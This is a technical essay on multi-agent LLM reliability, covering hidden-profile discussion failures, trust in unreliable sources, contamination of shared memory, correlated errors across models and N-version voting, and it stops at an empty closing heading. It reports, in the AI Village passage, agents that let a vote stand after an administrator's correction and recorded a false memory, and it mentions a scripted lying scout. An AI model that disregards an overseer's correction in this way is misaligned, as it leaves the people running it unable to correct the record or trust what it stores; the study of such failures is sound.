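An agent can also have a decisive fact and never mention it, or mention it once and not raise it again. Social psychologists have studied this in people since the 1980s with "hidden profile" tasks, in which the facts everybody knows favour a wrong option and the facts only one group member knows point to the right one.

One such task asks four agents where to evacuate people. All four know that East Town has shelter and volunteers, that West City has hotels with supplies, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. Each also knows one fact that the others don't. One knows that the river is just below the bridge to West City, another that a dam upstream is about to release water, a third that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town, and the fourth that a fire has blocked that truck. The agents must combine these facts to rule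 out the bridge and the tunnel, which leaves the driveway to North Hill.

Anthropic ran 400 episodes per model in which groups of four agents discussed a choice between two options, such as job candidates or properties to buy, and then voted. With most models, the right option won a majority in only 17% to 36% of episodes. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 agents reached about 85%. A single agent that had all the facts was right nearly 100% of the time.

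If four agents each voted by coin toss, the right option would get three or four votes in about 31% of episodes (5 in 16). Most of the groups therefore did about as well as random voters, although their members held all the facts they needed.

In *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) found a similar gap with 15 models on 65 tasks, including the evacuation task. Groups were right 30.1% of the time, while single agents with all the facts were right 80.7% of the time. Part of the gap comes from task selection, because the researchers kept a generated task only if GPT-4.1 agents scored at least 80% with all the facts and at most 20% with partial facts. But those agents were scored before any discussion, so the selection doesn't explain why discussion closed so little of the gap.

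People, like AI agents, do worse when each starts with only some of the facts, even after they discuss the problem. On three of the tasks, human accuracy rose from 12.5% before discussion to 38.5% after it, compared with 60.4% for people who had all the facts. The accuracy of GPT-4.1 agents rose from 0.8% to 23.3%, compared with 73.3% for agents that had all the facts.

The researchers then tested whether the agents failed to share facts or failed to use them. When the software attached everything an agent knew to its first message, accuracy on 18 tasks rose from 3.7% to 92.6% for GPT-4.1 and from 17.3% to 98.2% for Gemini-2.5-Flash. So the agents could use the facts once they had them. Adding an agent that summarised the discussion after each round helped much less, raising accuracy to 24.1% for GPT-4.1 and 71.3% for Gemini-2.5-Flash, because the summaries could include only what an agent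 had already mentioned. Telling the agents to share all their information also helped less than attaching it automatically. On three tasks, this instruction raised the accuracy of GPT-4.1 groups from 23.3% to 46.7%.

These results are another reason to give one agent all the facts if they fit in its context. Agents may still need a discussion if some of them aren't allowed to share their sources.

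### When suspicion helps and when it hurts

Anthropic also tested how agents handle an unreliable source. A listening agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, about a world it couldn't observe. Four scripted scouts reported on overlapping parts of that world, and one of them lied at a fixed rate about things that mattered. Nobody told the listener that a scout might be unreliable. As the lies became more frequent, accuracy in choosing routes fell to about 0.62 for agents on Sonnet models but stayed near 0.85 for agents on Mythos 5. One benchmark was a simple policy of ignoring a scout once two others had contradicted it.

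More suspicion would help a gullible listener here, but it would hurt in the hidden-profile tasks, where the lone report contradicting the consensus is true. Suppose the evidence so far favours option A over option B by 4 to 1, and a source that is right with probability r reports that B is correct. By Bayes' rule, the report multiplies the odds in favour of B by r / (1 − r), so the listener should switch to B only if r is above 0.8. A listener that assumes r = 0.9 for every source will follow both the liar and the honest holder of a decisive fact, while one that assumes r = 0.6 will follow neither. Anthropic therefore argues that adjusting a single level of trust can only fix one problem by making the other worse.

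The two experiments differ in what other agents can check. The scouts' reports overlap, so other scouts eventually contradict the liar. In a hidden-profile task, only one agent has the decisive fact, so no other agent can confirm or contradict it. A listener should therefore lower its trust in a source that others have contradicted, but not in one that merely lacks confirmation. To do this, it needs a record of who reported what. Mythos 5 did fairly well in both experiments, so one model can handle both situations. Still, more trusting listeners would fix only part of the hidden-profile problem, since they can't act on a fact that its holder never mentions.

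### Where agents keep information

Agents keep information in their private contexts, in shared files or message boards, and in long-term stores. Other agents can't read a private context, so an error in it does no harm elsewhere until the agent acts or sends a message. The context normally disappears when the run ends.

Every agent can read a shared file or message board, so one error there can reach the whole group. Agents may also fail to find or use the helpful information stored there. In the AI Village, for example, agents write guides for newcomers without telling them where the guides are, and they record lessons that they later have to learn again.

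A long-term store keeps entries from one run to the next. A search program usually picks the few entries that look most relevant to the current task and copies them into the agent's context. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of such memory systems, warns that checking each agent separately isn't enough if a shared store can carry corrupt or outdated entries from one agent to another.

### How a bad entry gets in

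*ConsistencyGate* (2026) describes agents that extract facts from conversations and write all of them to memory, including any that the model made up. A consistency check before writing reduced this contamination by 31.8% and 26.6% on two benchmarks of real conversations. Its main drawback was that it also kept out true facts that the conversation only implied.

The reliability of a shared store also depends on the program that writes to it. In a pilot experiment, *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) compared two ways of extracting facts from records, some of which the researchers had corrupted with outdated values. Fixed text patterns rejected many corrupted records, and the harm to the agent's results was at most 0.05. A language model accepted more of them, perhaps because it reads input more flexibly. The harm rose to 0.20, but this result was not significant after correction for multiple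 tests.

Other entries are true when an agent writes them but become false later. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) used 400 scenarios about everyday topics to test whether models notice such changes. Models often accepted an outdated fact when a question assumed it. They also struggled to see that a change in one fact can invalidate others, as when somebody moves to another city and their usual gym is no longer nearby. The best model scored 55.2%, according to *The Memory Trust Gap* (Hu and Ramachandran, 2026).

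### What happens when agents read it

In *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tracked false claims through a shared memory store. Six agents read sources for six rounds and proposed claims, and a rule determined which claims entered the store. A separate agent then answered a question using only the store. The researchers invented all the content so that the model couldn't know the answer from its training. They repeated the experiment with three small open models and with Claude Opus 5.

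When the store held one false claim about the question and no true one, the answering agent repeated the false claim in 97% to 99% of 553 trials. This partly reflects the design, because the agent had no other source. It declined to answer in all 1,551 trials in which the store was empty, so it wasn't just guessing. When the store held one true claim and one false one, the agent gave the false answer alone in 15% of 160 trials and gave both answers in another 29%. With three or more false claims beside one true claim, the share of trials in which it gave the false answer alone rose to 42%.

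Agents can also ignore a correct memory entry. In *When Does Memory Help?*, the search put the correct, latest value into the agent's context in 55 episodes on difficult tasks, but the agent used it in only 30. Developers who only measure whether the search finds the right entry will overestimate how much memory helps.

Whether an agent follows an outdated entry depends partly on the date attached to it. Hu and Ramachandran gave small Qwen3 models the current value from a trusted tool, such as a calendar showing a meeting in Room B, along with an old note that put the meeting in Room A. The largest model, with 8 billion parameters, always ignored the plain note. But when the researchers made the note look newer and more trustworthy, the model followed it every time. Dating the note just one day later than the current value caused a jump in errors. The date had a stronger effect on the larger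 models, apparently because they could read dates more accurately.

An agent can easily make an outdated fact look new by accident if it copies an old note into a new summary and the memory store adds the current date. Each entry should therefore keep the date of the original observation as well as the date the entry was written.

### How repetition reinforces it

Agents often write back what they have read. In the experiment by Li, Wang and colleagues, agents on Claude Opus 5 proposed an average of 8.3 claims per run when they could read the shared store and 2.2 when they couldn't. The total number of false entries hardly changed, with 28 when they could read it and 27 when they couldn't. Reading the store therefore mostly added agreement with claims that were already there. That agreement can still mislead a reader who counts each repetition as a separate source.

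A bad entry in a store of past work can also affect what agents do next. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) found that agents tend to imitate the past runs they retrieve, so an error in one run spreads to similar tasks. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes a cycle in which an agent stores a faulty rule drawn from its experience, acts wrongly because of it in a later task, and then derives another faulty rule from the record of that task. Deleting the first rule doesn't remove the second or the record it came from. The researchers found associations between earlier and later faulty rules that fit this account but don't prove that the earlier rules caused the later ones.

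Memory can get worse even if every experience in it is correct. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, gave GPT-5.4 the correct solutions to 19 puzzles that it had already solved without memory. The model summarised the solutions as lessons and rewrote the lessons after each puzzle. After ten rounds, it solved only about half of the same puzzles. Some of that drop could be luck, since the test included only puzzles the model had happened to solve before. In a larger test of ten runs on 33 puzzles, average accuracy fell from 58.5% without memory to 38.5% with the rewritten lessons. When the model summarised all 19 solutions in one pass, it still solved every puzzle, so the damage seems to come from repeated rewriting.

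Newer models reduce this problem but don't remove it. When agents had full control over their own memory, accuracy with GPT-5.5 started at 78%, peaked at 80% and ended at 68% after 400 steps. With Claude Sonnet 5, it rose from 40% to 58%, then fell to 48%, which was still better than having no memory.

### Recording the source and date

The simplest remedy is to store where each claim came from and when somebody observed it. The record of a hazard code, for example, would include the address of its page and the date a worker read it. In the tests by Hu and Ramachandran, adding the source and date to conflicting items raised accuracy from 41% to 95% for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 49% to 79% for the smallest model, which had 0.6 billion parameters. Removing the outdated item raised accuracy to 100% and 95% respectively, but the researchers knew which item was outdated, and that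 information is often unavailable in a real system.

A program can also use the source to decide what enters the store. Li, Wang and colleagues compared several rules of this kind. The results with Claude Opus 5 were:

| Rule for admitting a claim | False claims admitted | True claims admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Admit everything | 100% | 100% |
| A cited source supports it and nothing visible contradicts it | 67% | 53% |
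| A language model judges it | 47% | 44% |
| Two sources support it, after near-duplicates are removed | 25% | 11% |
| A fresh source of an official type supports it, without contradiction | 12% | 35% |

Only the rule based on official sources admitted a larger share of the true claims than of the false ones. The judge model did little better than chance. With Llama-3.1-8B, however, even the official-source rule admitted roughly 13% of both the true and the false claims.

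The rule depends on accurate labels. It kept out a reworded copy of a false claim when the copy was labeled as an ordinary web page. When a similar copy was labeled as an official register, the answering agent repeated the falsehood in 70% of trials. Removing duplicates stopped word-for-word copies, but reworded copies led to false answers in 65% to 72% of trials. A test rule given perfect information about which sources were copies stopped both kinds. It still admitted 95% of false claims that had a second, independent source, because independent sources can also be wrong.

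### Keeping the raw evidence

Keeping the original records lets an agent check a summary against them, but giving it both at once may not improve its results. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou compared kinds of memory on simulated household, shopping and science tasks. Agents with records of past runs succeeded 53.5% of the time on average, compared with 49.0% for agents with stored rules and 49.3% for agents with both. The best design, at 59.9%, stored only the records, wrote new guidance for a task when guidance seemed useful, and discarded it afterwards. In four direct comparisons, discarding the guidance instead of storing it raised success by 3 to 28 percentage points.

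Zhang and colleagues reached a similar result on their puzzles. Accuracy was 43.2% when the model had to keep rewriting its lessons, 64.0% when it could add and delete lessons but not edit them, and 76.6% when it kept the raw records. These were single agents learning from experience, so the results may differ for a store that many agents share. Raw records keep growing, and the researchers accept that agents will eventually need some kind of summary. A sensible compromise is to put short summaries in the context and link each one to a record that no agent can rewrite.

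### Collecting facts before opinions

Asking each agent for a private judgment before the discussion protects that judgment from the group's influence. *When Agents "Misremember" Collectively* (2026) found that nearly all the agents it tested could adopt a group's false memory of a checkable fact, and an earlier private answer at least shows that an agent has changed its answer. In a hidden-profile task, however, agents need to record their private facts rather than just their votes. GPT-4.1 agents chose the right option in such a task less than 1% of the time before discussion, so recording their votes would mainly preserve the wrong answer.

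Li, Naito and Shirado tested a short procedure based on this idea. For two rounds, each agent gave one or two relevant facts and a reason why the leading option might be wrong. Each agent then summarised the strongest evidence and voted. On 18 tasks, accuracy rose from 3.7% to 80.0% for GPT-4.1 and from 17.3% to 72.7% for Gemini-2.5-Flash.

In *Consilience* (Babu, Kaur and colleagues, 2026), a program steers the discussion. After each message, every agent reports how likely it thinks each option is. The program measures how much the agents disagree and whether the last message added anything new. It then prompts an agent for a new fact, usually the one that has spoken least, or prompts the agent that disagrees most to explain its position or challenge the leading option. When the program made these choices by fixed rules, average accuracy across 12 models was 0.83, compared with 0.26 when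 agents spoke in a fixed order. The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, still reached only 0.29.

The method takes a lot of computation, because the program may try every possible request before it chooses one. Its statistical guarantee covers only the quality of each step on the program's own scale, so the answer can still be wrong. For a small group, the two-round procedure takes less computation and is a reasonable place to start.

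### Expiry and correction

An expiry date works well for facts that change on a known schedule, such as stock levels or meeting rooms. It's less useful for facts that change without warning, because the entry may become false long before it expires. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) introduces a store that marks an entry as inactive when a newer one replaces it. This is close to removing the old entry, which worked best in the tests with outdated notes, as long as the store detects that the two entries conflict.

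Correcting an entry should also affect everything agents have derived from it. If each summary lists the entries it came from, a program can flag the summary for review when one of those entries changes. Without such links, errors that came from the original mistake may remain after the entry is corrected.

A correction also needs more authority than an ordinary message. In a game in the AI Village, the other agents voted out Claude Code, an agent that had suffered a technical failure. An administrator told them the next day that the failure had been real. The agents acknowledged this but let the vote stand, and one recorded in its memory that Claude Code had been "falsely claiming platform issues". A store could prevent this by letting an administrator lock a corrected entry so that agents can read but not rewrite it.

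## Measuring how often agents make the same error

A false entry in a shared store can give several agents the same wrong belief, but agents that share no memory can also make the same errors. The more often they do, the less a second or third agent helps. To measure how often this happens in a real system, a designer has to test the agents on the same items and count the errors they share.

### Where shared errors come from

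The most obvious source of shared errors is the model. Two agents running on the same model have the same gaps and tendencies from training, and models from different companies share much of their training text. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) examined six questions on which a panel of four models had agreed on a wrong answer. In four of them, the models had all followed the same convention or made the same simplification. On one question, for example, they all gave the heat of a reaction per mole, as chemists usually do, when the answer key gave it per gram. The other two cases turned out not to be genuine shared errors.

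A shared prompt can lead agents on different models to make the same error. If the instructions in the chemical pipeline don't mention that some hazard codes appear only in a footnote, all three safety agents may miss those codes.

Agents can also make the same error because they share a bad input. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) gives the examples of a corrupted search index, shared monitoring data and a common service behind the agents' tools. Using different models doesn't remove this cause.

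A model update can change every agent at once. Agents usually call a model by name, and the provider may later switch that name to a different version. Tunctürk and colleagues, for example, called GPT-5-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash without specifying a dated version. They suggest repeating a reliability assessment whenever the model version, the prompt or the mix of inputs changes.

Finally, agents can copy one another. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) measured this in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, using 48 newly generated songs. Each agent picked four titles, read the lyrics and decided which songs to recommend. For each of 13 models, 1,440 agents chose without seeing others' recommendations, while 16 separate groups of 720 agents saw a running count of them. Two random halves of the agents who saw no count recommended almost the same songs, but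 the groups that saw one ended up with different favourites despite starting under identical conditions. When the list was also sorted by count, the first 30 agents' recommendations predicted later ones better than the songs' popularity among agents who saw no count did, for all 13 models.

A song recommendation can't be wrong, so the experiment measures influence rather than error. To measure shared errors, a designer can make the same comparison using questions that have right answers, running the agents once in isolation and once in contact with each other. If they make the same errors more often when in contact, they are probably copying each other.

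### Counting joint failures

The measurement starts with a table that has a row for each agent and a column for each test item, with 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. Suppose agents A and B each assign the same 100 substances to one of four hazard classes, and each gets 30 wrong. If their failures were independent, both would be wrong on about 9 substances (0.3 × 0.3 = 9%), but suppose the table shows that both were wrong on 17.

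The correlation of the two failure records puts this excess on a standard scale. If the agents fail with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and both fail with probability p₁₂, it is

ρ = (p₁₂ − p₁p₂) / √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The correlation is 0 for independent failures and 1 for agents that always fail on the same items. For A and B it is (0.17 − 0.09) / 0.21, or about 0.38.

It also matters whether the agents give the same wrong answer, because a program that compares their answers can detect an error only when the answers differ. Each substance has three wrong classes, so agents that chose among them at random would match on about a third of the 17 joint failures, or about 6. Suppose A and B match on 12.

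*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) combines the two counts. At least one of A and B is wrong on 43 substances. Both are wrong on 17 of those (40%), and they give the same wrong answer on 12 of the 17 (71%). Multiplying the two shares gives 28%, the proportion of the 43 substances on which comparing the answers would not reveal an error.

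All these counts require knowing the right answers. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, describe a partial substitute for that knowledge. They ask each model separately whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether 61 is larger than 72. A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one, so if two models both do this, they share an error. The method gives only a minimum count of shared errors, because it misses cases in which both models consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one.

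### Allowing for accuracy and difficulty

Two agents can agree often because both are accurate. If each is right 90% of the time and their failures are independent, they are both right or both wrong on 82% of items. At 50% accuracy, the figure is 50%. A raw agreement rate is therefore weak evidence of shared errors until one subtracts the agreement expected by chance given the agents' accuracy.

Item difficulty has a similar effect. Suppose half of the 100 substances are easy and half are hard:

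| Substances | Number | A fails | B fails | Both fail | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Hard | 50 | 25 | 25 | 16 | 12.5 |
| All, ignoring difficulty | 100 | 30 | 30 | 17 | 9 |

The expected number of joint failures rises from 9 to 13 when calculated separately for easy and hard substances. Difficulty therefore explains four of the eight extra joint failures, and the other four need another explanation, such as a shared model or prompt.

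Designers should remove the effect of difficulty if they want to know whether a shared prompt causes errors, but they should leave it in if they want to predict how often the system will fail. When an item is so hard that every agent gets it wrong, their vote is wrong too. For that prediction, the test items should match the mix of tasks the system will handle in use.

Mistakes in the answer key can look like shared errors, because the key marks several correct agents wrong on the same item. In *LLMs as a Jury*, leaving out the two doubtful questions lowered the rate of unanimous errors from 3% to 2%. The problem was smaller in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), which tested models on rough numerical estimates. A check flagged possible answer-key mistakes in 5.5% of the items, and removing those items changed the models' average shared error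 by only 5.3%.

Small tests can also mislead. In the chemical pipeline, Tunctürk and colleagues observed no runs in which the agents on Gemini-2.5-Flash and Qwen2.5-VL-3B both failed, although about three would be expected if their failures were independent. This is almost no evidence about whether the agents tend to fail on the same inputs or different ones, because repeated runs on one substance tended to give the same result. One agent had failed on only one of the seven harder substances and the other on three, so the probability of no overlap by chance was 4/7. A designer should therefore count distinct items rather than runs.

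### How similar are the errors of different models?

Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, found that wrong answers are correlated across models. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one that compared team structures, did a much larger study in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. It covered more than 350 models, most of them on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. On Stanford's Helm leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. On a Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, they gave the same wrong answer 42.3% of the time, compared with 12.7% for random choice.

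More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Kim, Garg and colleagues estimated that, on Helm, sharing a company raised agreement on errors by 2.2 percentage points. They also estimated that two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on errors about 13.5 points more often than two average ones. In one case, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

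Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure called CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement):

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the average probability that two models choose the same option, based on the probabilities they give to each option, or on their final answers if only those are available. The chance level, c_exp, is the agreement expected from independent models with the same accuracy that spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. A κ of 0 means the models agree no more than expected by chance, and 1 is the maximum. A and B chose the same class for 69 substances, the 57 that both got right and 12 to which both gave the same wrong class. The chance level is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 / 3 = 0.52, so κ is 0.17 / 0.48, or about 0.35.

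Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each with models from other developers in its group. Similarity rose with accuracy on both sets of questions. It was only slightly higher on harder questions, from which they concluded that difficulty does not explain the trend. (They also found that models used as judges favour models similar to themselves.)

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, dispute how much of this similarity is real. They fitted a statistical model that gives each language model an ability and each question a difficulty, then measured the correlation that ability and difficulty could not explain. On data from the same two leaderboards, most correlations shrank sharply, and some became slightly negative.

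Jo and colleagues estimate a question's difficulty from the models' own answers, so if every model misses a question because of the same misconception, the method records a hard question instead of a shared error. When they used only OpenAI's models, those models seemed almost independent, but when they added other companies' models, the correlation among OpenAI's models reappeared. They conclude that the Helm data cannot show whether the models err independently. On the Hugging Face data, models formed clusters that seemed to reflect who had built them rather than what they were good at, which they take as evidence of some real similarity.

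One way around this problem is to measure an item's difficulty by how much people disagree about it. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) did this with 1,000 items, each of which 100 people had already answered. Nine models from seven families had to decide whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. The models' failure records had an average correlation of 0.39. Shuffling each model's failures among items of similar difficulty reduced this to 0.06, so difficulty for people explains only a small part of the correlation. Items may also be hard for models in ways that people don't notice, but for a designer that is a shared weakness too. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. In about half of the errors on those items, a model labelled a pair of sentences a contradiction when most people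 did not.

### Newer models and mixed families

Developers often try to reduce shared errors by mixing model families. Two other studies from 2026 allow a comparison with the results of Gorbett and colleagues, who tested 15 open models. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, compared 15 models that included Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt to judge labels for online shopping. The average correlations between failures were:

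| Study | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| *SynthAVE* | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| Chen, mixed questions | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen, harder questions | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Gorbett and colleagues | 0.36 | 0.26 |

Mixing model families reduced the correlation between models' errors each time, but most of it remained. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, the errors of 15 small models had a correlation of about 0.65, with no clear difference between pairs from the same family and pairs from different families.

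A lower correlation does not always mean fewer joint failures. Rearranging the formula for ρ gives

p₁₂ = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Replacing an agent with one from another model family may not reduce joint failures, even if it makes the pair's errors less correlated, because the new agent may fail more often. Suppose two agents each fail on 10% of items with a correlation of 0.36, so both fail on 4.2% of items. Replacing one of them with an agent from another family lowers the correlation to 0.26, but the new agent fails on 15% of items, and both now fail on 4.3%. Gorbett and colleagues found a similar result when they used simple classifiers to read judgments from the models' internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairs from different families jointly accepted 8.9% of false claims, compared with 9.8% for pairs from the same family. With another type, pairs from different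 families accepted more, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%.

Tieman and Markou propose choosing models by how differently they write. They compress pairs of answers to ordinary chat prompts and measure how many patterns the texts share beyond what their length and characters would predict. Among 38 models, pairs of models whose answers shared fewer patterns gave the same wrong answer less often on all ten benchmarks. The association was modest (an average of −0.22), so the method can help narrow the choice of models but can't replace a test on the actual task.

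Shared errors also appear outside general knowledge tests. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models failed a legal question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters in earlier research. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) partly disagrees, with a correlation of only 0.12 between its two best models, Claude and Gemini. But with just 62 questions, that figure is uncertain by about 0.25 either way, so it is compatible with several of the correlations in the table.

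*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) measured dependence between agents that carried out whole tasks. It used the odds ratio, which is the odds that one agent fails when the other has failed, divided by the odds that it fails when the other has succeeded. For A and B, this is (17/13) / (13/57), or about 5.7. The ratios in the study ranged from 18.5, for agents that worked in parallel on models from different vendors, to 784, for two agents that worked in sequence on the same model. In a sequence, the first agent's failure can give the second one bad input, but the dependence also appeared when the agents never saw each other's output. The study concludes that a second agent on the same model provides almost no independent evidence.

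Asking one model the same question several times can also miss errors, because the model may repeat the same wrong answer. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on and off. On science questions with four options, two wrong answers from the 32-billion-parameter model matched 61% of the time without reasoning and 74% with it. The model made fewer errors with reasoning, so it was still worth using, but the remaining errors were harder to detect by repeating the question.

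### Identical choices

Agents can also cause trouble by all making the same choice, even if that choice would be fine for one agent alone. When Anthropic started 30 agents on one model at the same time to build a game, 18 created a branch (a separate line of work in the shared code) called "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop, several agents in different runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission", although nobody had suggested a subject. In another experiment, agents that shared a job queue kept sending it requests to run their jobs, up to 30 times a second. In one run, the queue accepted 117 of their 2.4 million requests.

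Frequent requests may be sensible for one agent, but they overwhelm the system when every agent makes them. A table of right and wrong answers would not show this, so designers also need to test the agents together, using the resources they will share.

These examples show that agents can behave very similarly, but they don't show how often agents make the same error, and a designer can't calculate a correlation from them. A branch name has no right answer, and there is no chance level to compare 18 of 30 with. The agents also had the same model, instructions and starting time. Anthropic expects more variety in real use, where agents have different histories and often run on different models.

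### The beta-factor model

Engineers most often describe shared failures with the beta-factor model. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) credits it to Fleming and notes that it remains the default in standards such as IEC 61508, which covers electronic safety systems. The model divides each component's failures into those that affect it alone and those that affect the whole group, and the beta factor is the fraction in the second category. Tunctürk and colleagues apply the model to agents and write this fraction as γ.

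Suppose each of three agents fails with probability p. The shared cause then strikes with probability c = γp, and all three agents fail. When it doesn't strike, each agent fails independently with probability

r = (p − c) / (1 − c)

which keeps its total failure probability at p. A majority vote fails if the shared cause strikes, or if it doesn't and at least two agents fail on their own:

F = c + (1 − c)(3r² − 2r³)

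With p = 0.1 and γ = 0.2, c is 0.02 and r is about 0.082, so the vote fails with probability 0.039. Other values give:

| Failure probability of each agent | γ = 0 | γ = 0.2 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0003 | 0.0022 | 0.0051 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.028 | 0.039 | 0.058 | 0.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.216 | 0.213 | 0.220 | 0.3 |

Shared causes raise the vote's failure rate by the largest factor when individual agents rarely err. At p = 0.01, a γ of 0.2 makes the vote fail about seven times as often as independence predicts. At p = 0.3, the same γ changes the failure rate little, because independent failures already defeat the vote so often. The rate drops slightly because the shared cause concentrates failures on the same items, leaving fewer to defeat the vote on other items. Adding more agents cannot bring the failure rate below γp, since the shared cause affects all of them.

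If two agents fail equally often, the model gives an estimate of γ from their joint failures:

γ = (p₁₂ − p²) / (p(1 − 2p + p₁₂))

For A and B, this is 0.08 / 0.171, or about 0.47. The estimate includes joint failures caused by difficulty, as it should if the aim is to predict how often the system fails.

When the agents differ in quality, Tunctürk and colleagues apply γ to the failure rate of the best one, because a cause that makes all the agents fail can't occur more often than the best one fails. In the chemical pipeline, raising γ from 0 to 1 increased the upper estimate of the vote's failure rate only from 0.061 to 0.071, because GPT-5-mini rarely failed and so all three agents could share few failures. But this version of the model leaves out causes that make only the two weaker agents fail, which would also make the vote fail.

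### The effective number of agents

Another way to express correlation is to ask how many independent agents would provide the same information. For n agents with an average correlation ρ between their failures, the effective number is

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The formula comes from the variance of an average. If n independent estimates each have variance σ², their average has variance σ²/n. If every pair has correlation ρ, the variance becomes σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n, the same as for n_eff independent estimates. Nine agents with a correlation of 0.5 are therefore equivalent to 9/5 = 1.8 independent ones. As n grows, n_eff approaches 1/ρ but never exceeds it, so at this correlation even a thousand agents are equivalent to fewer than two independent ones.

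By this measure, Kohli's nine models were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones, and five of them would have been equivalent to 1.96 on average. The 21 combinations in *SynthAVE* were equivalent to about 2.6, and a model from a new family added more than a new prompt for a model already on the panel. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) estimated that five models provided about 1.6 independent evaluations.

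The effective number describes the precision of an average, so it does not directly give the accuracy of a vote. The panel in *SynthAVE* still outperformed every member, while Kohli's panel scored 72.0%, compared with 71.8% for its best member.

Pairwise correlations also aren't enough to calculate how often every agent in a group fails at once. If three agents each fail on half of the items, with no correlation between any two of them, all three could fail together on none of the items or on a quarter of them. In a larger test of 67 models from 21 providers, Chen found that all the models failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%, whereas a statistical model fitted to all the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. Because 17 is a small count, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%. Still, counting these shared failures needs no extra testing, since the table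 of results already shows which items every agent failed.

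## Combining several answers to the same task

When several agents answer the same question, a program has to combine their answers into one output, usually by majority vote. The value of the vote depends on how often the agents fail together. Software engineers were testing for shared failures among human programmers decades before language models could write code.

### N-version programming

In N-version programming, which dates from 1978, several teams write separate programs from one specification. The system runs all of them on every input, and a voter outputs the majority result. The method relies on different people making different mistakes. If three programs each fail on one input in a thousand and their failures are independent, the vote fails on about three inputs in a million.

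The best-known test of this assumption was published in 1986 in Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students at two American universities each write their own version of a program for a simple anti-missile system. The program reads up to 100 radar points, checks 15 conditions (for example, whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius) and decides whether to launch an interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each student because a common set might have removed the same faults from every version. They then ran all 27 versions on one million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a reference program.

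Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But on 1,255 inputs at least two programs failed, and on two of those inputs eight did. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), a blog post that reanalyses the data, estimates that if failures were independent, two or more programs would have failed on only 127 inputs. Programs from different universities also failed together, so a shared teacher can't fully explain the overlap.

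Knight and Leveson attributed the shared faults they examined to gaps in the student programmers' knowledge, not to the specification. For example, a program can test whether three points lie on a line by measuring the angle at one of them. The points line up if the angle is 0° or 180°, and more than one student forgot one of these cases. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but the students had to use a supplied comparison function that ignored small differences, and in borderline cases it gave different results for cosines than for angles.

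Voting still helped a great deal. In *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000) calculated from the same data that the average program failed on 698 inputs in a million. A vote of three programs failed on 37 on average, 19 times fewer. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed on about one input in a million. Part of the gain came from outvoting a single poor program that produced half of all the failures. When that program was excluded, the vote failed 11 times less often than the average program. In another experiment, with 20 programs and simulated sensor faults, the improvement ranged from 2-fold to 64-fold depending on which sensors had failed. A designer therefore can't take an improvement factor from one project and apply it to the next.

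### Why separately written programs fail together

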